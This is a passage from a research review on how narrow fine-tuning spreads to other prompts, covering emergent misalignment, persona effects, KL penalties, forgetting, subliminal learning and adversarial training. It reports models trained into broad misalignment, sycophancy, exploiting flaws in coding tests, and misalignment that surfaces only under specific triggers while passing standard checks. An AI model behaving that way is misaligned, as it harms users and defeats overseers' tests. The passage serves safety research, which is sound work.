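The effect appears even in a model with three weights. The model gives a bad answer with probability σ(z), where σ is the function in the DPO loss and z is the sum of a shared weight and either a coding weight or a medical weight, depending on the prompt. Both probabilities start at 5 percent. With the weights in the order shared, coding, medical, the gradient of the bad answer's log probability is (0.95, 0.95, 0) on the coding prompt and (0.95, 0, 0.95) on the medical prompt, so the two gradients overlap by 0.95², or 0.90. One step of size 0.1 toward the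 bad coding answer raises its probability to 6.0 percent and that of the bad medical answer to 5.5 percent.

If training continues until the model gives a bad answer to the coding prompt 95 percent of the time, it gives a bad answer to the medical prompt 50 percent of the time, even though the training data contain no medical prompts. The medical rate depends on how strongly the shared weight acts on both prompts. The table shows results for different values of s, a strength that multiplies the shared weight, with the coding prompt trained to the same 95 percent each time.

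| Strength s of the shared weight | Bad answers, coding prompt | Bad answers, medical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 15% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% |

The formula is accurate for one small step of plain gradient descent. Over a whole training run the gradients change, and common training algorithms rescale the step for each weight, so nobody can use the formula to predict how a large model will answer every other prompt.

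### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The trained model answered no when the researchers asked whether it was aligned with human values.

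Betley and colleagues compared this model with others trained on control datasets, including secure code and data from earlier research on removing refusals. They concluded that the effect differs from a loss of refusals and that it requires training data that implies malicious intent. They later found the effect in base models too. When the text labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", 58.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6 percent after training on secure code.

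In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison in four models. They took eight open-ended questions from the original research, sampled 30 answers to each, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Alignment before | Alignment after secure code | Alignment after insecure code | Coherence after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
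| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 42.5 |

GPT-4o is the clearest case because its answers stayed coherent and training on secure code did not lower its alignment score. Both Qwen models became much less coherent even after training on secure code, so general damage from narrow training may explain part of the drop in their alignment scores. The judge gave a valid alignment score to only 140 of the 240 answers from the Qwen3.5 model trained on insecure code.

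Training on secure code also changed behavior on unrelated prompts. Costa and Vicente asked the models to play 100 characters and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its ratings before training, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. A developer who checked only for harmful answers would have missed the change caused by secure code.

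In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than training on insecure code, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" among 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

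### Which prompts change most

Betley and colleagues found more misalignment on prompts that resembled the training data, such as those requesting answers in Python. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured this resemblance before any harmful training by comparing the original model's internal states on each test prompt with its average state on the training data. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

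Prompts can resemble each other in subject or in the kind of task they request. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained a model on harmful answers from one cell at a time, then tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both let a model tell the user what to do. A developer who trains on medical advice and then tests only medical summaries could therefore miss harm that would show up in financial advice.

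Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, from the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings tended to draw more misaligned answers after training. A low failure rate on prompts that leave little room is therefore weak evidence that the model has not changed.

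A further experiment used artificial token sequences and a small model trained from scratch. In it, "misaligned" meant only that the model gave the second of two valid answers. The change spread to more subjects from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it had learned poorly. The comparison covered six tasks, and the sequences had no harmful content, so the experiment shows how such a change can spread but doesn't predict rates for real models.

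Good behavior also spread to other prompts. When Askin and colleagues trained the misaligned models on good answers from a single cell, the misalignment rate on a broad set of prompts usually fell to nearly zero, regardless of which task had caused the misalignment.

Overlap between features inside the network may explain some of these patterns. Features are directions in a model's internal states that correspond to particular kinds of content. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) derives the spread of misalignment from gradients, much like the formula above, and tests the idea on these features. Features from data that causes misalignment were closer to features for harmful behavior than those from other data. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5 percent, far more than removing examples at random.

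### The tokens that conversations share

Chat models receive every request inside a template, which adds fixed tokens to mark who is speaking and ends with a short header for the assistant's turn. Because this header is the same in every conversation, it could act like the shared weight in the three-weight model. Results from Betley and colleagues' base models fit this idea. The rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code was 58.2 percent with the labels "User" and "Assistant", but 5.6 percent with "User_1" and "User_2".

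Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how the system prompt used in training affects the spread of four learned behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and exploiting flaws in coding tests. They trained two models for each pairing of a behavior with one of 15 system prompts, 120 models in all. They defined the *narrowness* of a behavior as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", mentions of goblins spread widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, the mentions mostly occurred only under the prompt used in training.

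The internal states of the original models helped predict the difference. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average state under each system prompt and its state with no system prompt. Greater distance correlated with narrower behavior, at an average of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

To find which tokens a learned behavior depended on, researchers ran each trained model with its internal states at certain tokens replaced by those of the untrained model. If the behavior declined, it had depended on those tokens. Behaviors that spread widely to other prompts depended more on the assistant header, while those that spread less depended more on the tokens of the system prompt.

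Earlier training can also make the effects of later training spread more widely across prompts. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model, without a system prompt, to mention goblins. When they then trained the same behavior under other system prompts, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. In another test, they used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a playful system prompt as it would under the default. When they later trained it to flatter users under the playful prompt, narrowness was 5.6 points instead of 26.0. An auditor who knew only the latest dataset could not have predicted either result.

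These experiments change the training and observe the effect, so they are stronger evidence than the correlations. They support the idea that the shared tokens play a role, but the interpretation remains open. Zhao and colleagues believe that the header carries a default character, or *persona*, that influences all the others. They did not study emergent misalignment, however, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

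### Divergence on the new task and forgetting elsewhere

If one update affects many prompts, the size of the change on sampled prompts may indicate the size of the change elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this for *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning on written answers and others with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They then tested all the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

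When models scored the same on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. To find out why, the researchers built a small version of the experiment that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a network to recognize digits and clothing, then trained it further only on whether digits were odd or even. They measured forgetting on the clothing images and compared it with how far the network had moved from the original, measured as KL divergence on the digits.

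In the small network, a single curve fitted both training methods and explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71. Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the small network, with an R² of 0.80 for total variation distance and between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of how far the weights or internal states had moved.

These results use forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one. Forward KL is high when the trained model almost never gives answers that the original often gave. Reverse KL, which is more commonly used as a penalty, predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network, with an R² of 0.93.

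At each training step in the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the update with the gradient direction that would most increase errors on clothing. Steps that caused a larger KL change on digits tended to point more in that direction. They can't yet explain this pattern, which they observed rather than derived from the overlap formula.

### Why on-policy training stays closer

Many different policies can solve the same task. Suppose the original model gives correct answer A 40 percent of the time, correct answer B 10 percent and wrong answers 50 percent. An idealized on-policy method samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them, so the trained model still gives A four times as often as B. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only B replaces A with B. Both methods reach 99 percent accuracy in the table.

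| Policy | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong | KL(π₀ ‖ π), nats | KL(π ‖ π₀), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| On-policy | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Supervised on B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.20 | 2.16 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only correct samples gives the policy with the lowest KL(π ‖ π₀) among all fully correct policies. They extend this result to repeated policy updates, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. In the experiments, however, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π). The theorem therefore helps explain the experiments but does not prove that on-policy training prevents forgetting.

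Two more experiments suggest that the final policy matters more than the algorithm. In the small network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found that on-policy data reduce forgetting. Their tests for forgetting included two safety datasets. When Llama-3.1-8B learned arithmetic puzzles from a larger model's written answers, its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 36.4 percentage points. With reinforcement learning, it rose by 0.5 points. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments, so the penalty was not the main reason that reinforcement learning caused little forgetting. Models also forgot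 much less in supervised training when they generated fresh answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data.

On-policy training with a harmful training signal can make a model behave much worse on other prompts, even when every prompt and answer in the data looks harmless. Askin and colleagues had a student model answer harmless prompts, then trained it toward the probabilities a misaligned teacher model gave each token of those answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the student's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 67.2 percent, and to 24.5 percent when the training prompts were mathematics problems. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, filtering out the student's misaligned answers before training did not reduce the effect.

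### When larger divergence does not mean more forgetting

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(π₀ ‖ π) and forgetting across models, methods and tasks, so a linear fit explains about 27 percent of the variation. The table shows some cases that don't fit. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and Countdown is a set of arithmetic puzzles.

| Model and new task | Training | KL on new task | Drop on other tasks (points) |
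|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, own initial answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | Supervised, own initial answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

For both models trained on MMLU, the run with the larger KL had less forgetting. The last row has the largest KL in the table and no forgetting. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so differences in answer length may account for part of the gap between tasks, but they can't easily explain why larger KL went with less forgetting on MMLU. Reinforcement learning had lower KL and less forgetting than supervised training on every task with these two models. KL therefore separated the two kinds of training better than it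 ranked the supervised runs.

### Predicting many runs and bounding one model

A similar regularity exists for harmful behavior. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to one line:

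Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate in the training domain)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, where 50 percent is 0 and 90 percent is 1.28. For example, if a were −1 and b were 0.5, a model with an unsafe rate of 90 percent in medicine would have a rate of 36 percent in the other domain. The R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main comparison, which also covered flattery.

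Changing the usual training settings mostly made the behavior weaker or stronger in both domains together. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly found that none of the 29 learning-rate schedules it tried on one model and dataset achieved better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that a KL penalty can keep the harm narrow, although the general solution has a lower loss.

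The line was less accurate for models it had not been fitted to. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² for unsafe advice was 0.67. With extreme sports as the training domain and medicine as the test domain, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66. With a = −1 again, a slope of 0.16 would turn a 90 percent rate in the training domain into 21 percent elsewhere instead of 36. The line also depends on which layers are trained. For all ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers gave a flatter line than updating only the first three.

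Even a perfect fit would cover only domains where someone had measured the behavior, because fitting the line requires data from both domains. It would give a statistical estimate for similar runs, but it wouldn't bound the worst case. In the three-weight model, training moves the coding prompt from 5 to 95 percent in every row of the table, so the KL divergence on that prompt is always 2.65 nats, in either direction. The rate of bad medical answers still ranges from 5 to 85 percent. Runs with the same strength s would fall on one curve, and KL on the coding prompt would predict their medical rate perfectly. For a new model with an unknown s, the same KL would be consistent with any rate in that range. A bound would require a limit on how strongly training affects each unseen prompt, which measurements on the training prompts alone can't provide.

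## Does a penalty measured on one set of prompts protect behavior on others?

A penalty measured on one set of prompts often protects behavior on others, at least on the questions researchers have tested. In the most direct experiment, a KL penalty computed only on narrow training data prevented about 90% of the misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but it also stopped the model from learning some harmless tasks. Penalties computed on other prompts avoid much of this interference, but their protection can weaken as new prompts become less similar to the penalized ones.

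### A penalty on the training prompts

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The answers in them contain subtle harm, such as code with security flaws or bad legal advice. For each dataset, the researchers trained on 5,400 examples and minimized

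loss = −ln π(y | x) + λ · (KL divergence between the trained and the original model)

Both terms use the same training examples, so the penalty never involves a prompt from outside the dataset. The researchers set λ to 0.1 and asked the model open-ended questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to these questions.

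| Training data | No safeguard | KL penalty | Feature-distance penalty | 5% random safe data | 5% selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Each figure comes from a single training run. A second figure for legal advice with the same KL penalty is 3.0 percent rather than 2.2, which gives some idea of the noise. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered the rate from 40.8 to 5.8 percent for legal data and from 35.4 to 2.5 percent for medical data. The penalty also made incoherent answers much rarer, so the improvement can't be due to misaligned answers being replaced by incoherent ones.

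Part of the protection came from the model learning less in training. With the penalty, the share of harmful answers fell from 51.7 to 35.8 percent on new medical questions and from 22.7 to 8.7 percent on new legal questions. A developer who wants no harmful advice at all would welcome this drop. But the penalty discourages any change in the answers, wanted or not, and Kaczér and colleagues also looked for harmless tasks that it would block.

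The KL penalty kept the model from learning algebra problems with swapped operators, where for example + means multiply and × means add. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30 to 38 percent of these problems right, depending on the swap. With the penalty, it got at most 1 percent right, no better than before training. The penalty did not hurt performance on reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored zero on them before training, 41.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6 percent with the penalty.

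A plausible reason for the difference is that the original model strongly predicts the usual meaning of + but makes only weak predictions about Faroese. Raising an answer's probability to 90 percent adds 3.8 nats to the penalty if the original model gave it 1 percent, and 12.1 nats if the original gave it one in a million. The penalty is therefore largest for tasks that contradict the original model's strong predictions.

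The feature-distance penalty applies to changes in the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. It had almost no effect on misalignment at any of five strengths, although the strongest was 100 times the weakest. It also left the harmful advice in the training domain almost unchanged. The penalty may have been too weak to constrain anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether limiting changes in internal states could work.

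### Mixing in safe examples

A developer can also add ordinary requests with good answers to the training data. Adding 5 percent extra data, or about 270 randomly selected examples, substantially reduced misalignment on all four datasets. Adding more reduced it further but often made the model less coherent. With 50 percent extra data added to the legal dataset, 27.7 percent of the model's general answers were incoherent.

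Kaczér and colleagues got better results by choosing the examples. They scored each candidate by

(average loss under misaligned models − loss under the original model) / loss under the original model

so that the highest scores went to answers that misaligned models found much less likely than the original did. None of these misaligned models had learned from the dataset under test. Many top candidates were refusals, which seemed to make the model less coherent, so the researchers removed them. The selected data protected general behavior about as well as the KL penalty or better, and they did not stop the model from learning the swapped operators. They also left harmful medical advice at 52.4 percent. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, because it shows that a customer could still teach the model a narrow task.

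But a low rate of misaligned answers to general questions can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chats. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate under that system prompt was still 22.3 percent.

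The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on a mix of 20 percent poisonous fish recipes and 80 percent ordinary recipes. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. Similarly, models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful chats, rather than on both together, passed the standard test but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code data. These experiments did not include a KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would hide misalignment in the same way.

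### Moving the penalty to other prompts

The three-weight model from the discussion of insecure code can show what happens when the penalty is measured on different prompts. Suppose the model also has a legal weight, which adds to the shared weight on legal prompts. It starts out giving bad answers 5 percent of the time on every kind of prompt, and training pushes it toward bad answers on coding prompts. The penalty is the KL divergence from the starting model.

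| KL penalty | Bad answers, coding | Bad answers, medical | Bad answers, legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| On coding prompts, λ = 1 | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| On medical prompts, very strong | 95% | 5% | 27% |
| On medical prompts and seven other kinds, very strong | 95% | 5% | 9% |

In the second row, training stops when the gain from making the coding answer more likely no longer outweighs the penalty. By then, the shared weight has moved less than half as far as it would without a penalty, so behavior changes less on every other kind of prompt, but the model has learned only part of its task.

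In the third row, the model learns the whole task and its medical answers don't change. Training does this partly by raising the shared weight by 1.96 and lowering the medical weight by the same amount, so the two changes cancel on medical prompts. Nothing cancels the higher shared weight on legal prompts, where bad answers become more than five times as common even though the measured KL divergence is zero. When more kinds of prompt are penalized, raising the shared weight requires more of these separate corrections, so training raises it less. The rate of bad legal answers then falls, but not back to 5 percent.

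### Keeping harmful advice within medicine

Soligo et al. used a penalty on other domains to test whether a model can learn to give harmful advice in only one. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Without the penalty, it gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as close parallels in other domains, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. During training, they penalized the model's KL divergence from the original chat model on these rewritten examples.

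The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but no misaligned answers to the general test questions. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not achieve this. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the mixture. General misalignment disappeared only when the researchers cut that share to a twelfth, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

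With weaker penalties, models sometimes passed the general test even though they had learned the broad behavior. The researchers discovered this by scaling up the change that training had made to the weights, which caused misaligned answers to appear. Models trained with stronger penalties passed this test too.

A test can miss a change in behavior that shows up when the weight change from training is scaled up. Suppose the original model gives a certain misaligned answer once in 10,000 times, and training raises the log-odds of that answer by 4. Its probability is then 0.5 percent, and a test of 100 answers will miss it 58 percent of the time. If doubling the weight change also doubles the shift in log-odds, the probability becomes 23 percent. Large networks don't respond so regularly, but scaling can still make a rare behavior common enough for a small test to catch.

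### Why the general solution wins without a penalty

When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model on the medical data, it became generally misaligned. To understand why, they compared the narrow and general solutions in two ways.

They first rescaled each weight change to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and it did so with a smaller change. They then replaced part of each weight change with random noise, using

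x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where x is the learned change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount. For any given ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more. The general solution is therefore easier to reach and harder to disturb.

A model that is harmful everywhere fits bad medical advice better than one that is harmful only in medicine. This may be because the narrow model must first recognize a medical question, and even rare mistakes can add a lot to the loss. Suppose the general model always gives the next training token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95 percent of cases but only 0.001 in the other 5 percent, when it fails to apply the rule. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its loss is also higher, at 0.83. One objection is that such failures should be rare, because language models recognize medical questions very easily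 and could tend to treat doubtful ones as medical. The measurements show that the general solution has the lower loss, but not that this is the reason.

The search over learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides some independent support. Changing how fast the model learned did not produce a narrow solution, but changing the objective did.

### Small proxy sets

For each medical example, Soligo et al. had a parallel example in another domain. But a developer may have only a few hundred examples of good behavior and not know where bad behavior will appear. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods under such conditions. Their examples of good behavior, which they call *proxy* data, made up less than a quarter of the training data and did not cover the full range of test questions.

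In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B learned from harmful medical advice, with about 300 helpful and harmless chats as the proxy. Mixing the chats into the training data slightly lowered alignment on general questions. Giving the chats more weight raised alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same chats gave one of the two best trade-offs between alignment and learning the task. The other came from DPO, which also used misaligned answers.

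Overfitting probably explains much of this gap. Mixing trains the model to reproduce one written answer to each chat, so the model can lower its loss by memorizing those answers. A KL penalty compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those of the original model. The penalty starts at zero and rises only if the model changes, so the model gains nothing by memorizing. As the medical weight showed, though, a model can still preserve its behavior on the penalized prompts with a correction that does not extend to others.

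Plain mixing failed here but worked for Kaczér and colleagues, who also added about 300 examples. Their examples covered a wide range of ordinary requests, while the chats came from a small set. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results when they mixed in a more varied safety dataset. The variety of the proxy data may therefore matter more than the number of examples, although the two groups also used different models and tests.

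The second experiment concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Gemma-2b-it learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, most often in mathematics and less often in questions about capital cities and medicine.

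The researchers' proxy data were conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. A KL penalty on these conversations and a penalty on changes in internal states were both promising. Gradient projection, which removes from each training step the part that would affect the proxy data, gave the best trade-off. The results varied widely over six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. When the researchers varied the proxy, only corrections of divisor problems prevented sycophancy on divisor problems. They say their evidence that protection depends on similarity of meaning is partly anecdotal.

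### Colored points

Azarbal and colleagues built a small artificial task to study this dependence. They taught Gemma2-2b-it to assign a color to a point based on its position and an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The model learned the rule perfectly, including for new words and points.

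They then trained it on different colors for positive emotions only, and accuracy in all the other categories fell to zero. When they added 20 points with a single word from another category, the model got that word right but usually improved little on other words, even in the same category. Random strings were an exception, since adding one string restored much of the accuracy on unseen strings.

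With five words from a category, the model recovered more of that category, and for objects, foods, actions and animals the improvement spread to other categories. Negative emotions recovered slowly and rarely improved other categories. They were closest to the category whose colors had changed, and the model apparently had difficulty changing one without the other. This suggests that a developer should worry most about prompts that resemble the new training data, and that safe examples from a distant subject may do little to protect behavior on those prompts. The experiment mixed in proxy examples and did not use a KL penalty, so it shows how mixing can fail but not whether a penalty would fail on the same words.

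### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, someone could have found the harmful or one-sided answers by reading the data. *Subliminal learning* is harder to detect. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. A penalty on the training prompts is attractive here because people may not know which trait to look for.

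*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a penalty on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The student models trained on number sequences or solutions to school math problems, all written by teacher models with a favorite animal. The penalty was the KL divergence of the original model from the student on the training answers. It stayed at full strength for the first pass through the data, then faded to zero over the next two.

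The researchers asked the students about their favorite animal throughout training. Training on numbers raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 points with it. For mathematics, the penalty reduced the average increase from 3.3 to 0.9 points, and accuracy still rose by 22 points, compared with 23 without it. The penalty failed in some cases. When Gemma-3-4B learned from a teacher that loved wolves, the probability rose from 3 to 57 percent without the penalty and still reached 23 percent with it.

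In another test, the teacher wrote its math solutions in French. The researchers then gave the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, questions in English. The table shows how often the student answered in French, averaged over training, and its math accuracy afterward.

| KL penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
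| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First epoch, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Averaging over training puts the late penalty at a disadvantage, because the average includes two epochs before that penalty began. Averaging does not explain the early penalty's good result. French remained rare throughout the last two epochs, when the early penalty was no longer applied, and the student learned almost as much mathematics as it did without a penalty.

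Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably pass misalignment from teacher to student in this way, so they could not test whether the penalty would prevent it. They also don't know how the early penalty works.

### When regularization makes the transfer stronger

A penalty on something other than the model's answers can have the opposite effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that restricting the student could increase subliminal learning, though they had expected the reverse. One restriction was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The lower the rank of this addition, the fewer directions the change can take. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student that could change all its weights named the cat as its favorite animal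 3 percent of the time, while a student limited to rank 1 did so 87 percent of the time.

Penalties on the size of the addition also strengthened the transfer. With rank 128 and 10,000 sequences, adding a penalty raised the rate at which the student chose the cat from zero to about 80 percent. Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favors simple changes, and that preferring cats is a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than memorizing thousands of sequences. Soligo et al. similarly found that general misalignment required a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment. Limiting the size of the change might therefore favor the general solution.

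These results don't contradict those of Yanagisawa and colleagues, because the penalties apply to different quantities. A small change in the weights can change the answers a lot, and a KL penalty penalizes the change in the answers. In a related experiment with DPO, Feng and colleagues found more transfer when they raised β, which is nominally the coefficient of a KL penalty. But the DPO loss involves only the stored pairs, so a larger β gives no direct control over other answers.

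For each setup, Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherently. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but a developer would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts new number sequences. At rates chosen that way, the preference for cats still passed most strongly to low-rank students, while preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed to any students.

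### What decides how far a penalty reaches

What the model gives up depends largely on which prompts are used to measure the penalty. If they are the training prompts, the penalty opposes the new task as well as its side effects. Measuring it on other prompts leaves the model free to learn the task, as with the model that gave bad advice only in medicine, but someone has to choose prompts that represent the behavior worth protecting. We can't tell from the published figures which approach protects better, because Kaczér's group and Soligo's used different models, data and tests.

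The strength of the penalty matters just as much. Kaczér and colleagues tried five strengths (λ) for the penalty on training prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers at each one.

| λ | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Code data: general questions | Code data: coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8 | 51.7 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 1.1 | 52.5 |
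| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 0.5 | 50.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.04 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 5.7 |

At λ = 0.03, general misalignment fell by almost half for the medical data and by nearly 90 percent for the code data, with little change in the harmful behavior that the data taught. The penalty therefore does more than slow down learning. But its protection differed greatly between the two datasets, and a developer could not have predicted this from the training data. The researchers chose λ = 0.1 partly because it cut misalignment on the general questions by more than 90 percent. Their main results use the same questions, so protection on new questions could be somewhat weaker.

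Whether protection lasts after the penalty is removed seems to depend on what the remaining training rewards. Soligo et al. continued to train on bad medical advice, and the model drifted back to the general solution, which fits that data better. In the French experiment, the student could apparently keep improving at mathematics without switching languages. Neither group derived a rule for predicting whether protection will last, so a developer who trains a protected model further without the penalty would have to test its general behavior again.

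## Which methods reach beyond the sampled prompts?

Adversarial training, training on reasons and limits on a network's internal features have all improved behavior on prompts outside the training data. Each still depends on a sample of attacks, prompts or internal states, and none comes with a proven limit on how the model behaves outside that sample. The pessimistic imitator does have such a proof, but nobody knows how to compute one for a large model. Researchers have also begun to estimate the probability of failures they can't find, but so far only in very small models.

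### Training on the failures that attackers find

*Adversarial training* means searching for inputs on which a model does badly and training it on them. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to choose the weights that minimize

average over examples (x, y) of [the largest loss on any x′ close to x]

Ordinary training checks one point per example, whereas this objective covers the whole neighborhood around it. If training could compute the largest loss exactly, a value of zero would rule out errors on every variation in those neighborhoods. That computation is infeasible for text, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10¹⁷ ways to change three tokens in a 20-token prompt. Developers instead train on the worst variations that an attack finds.

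*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt with language models at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. One model added a sentence to short story excerpts, and a classifier blocked any sentence it scored as describing an injury to a character. The classifier failed when it let through a sentence that described such an injury.

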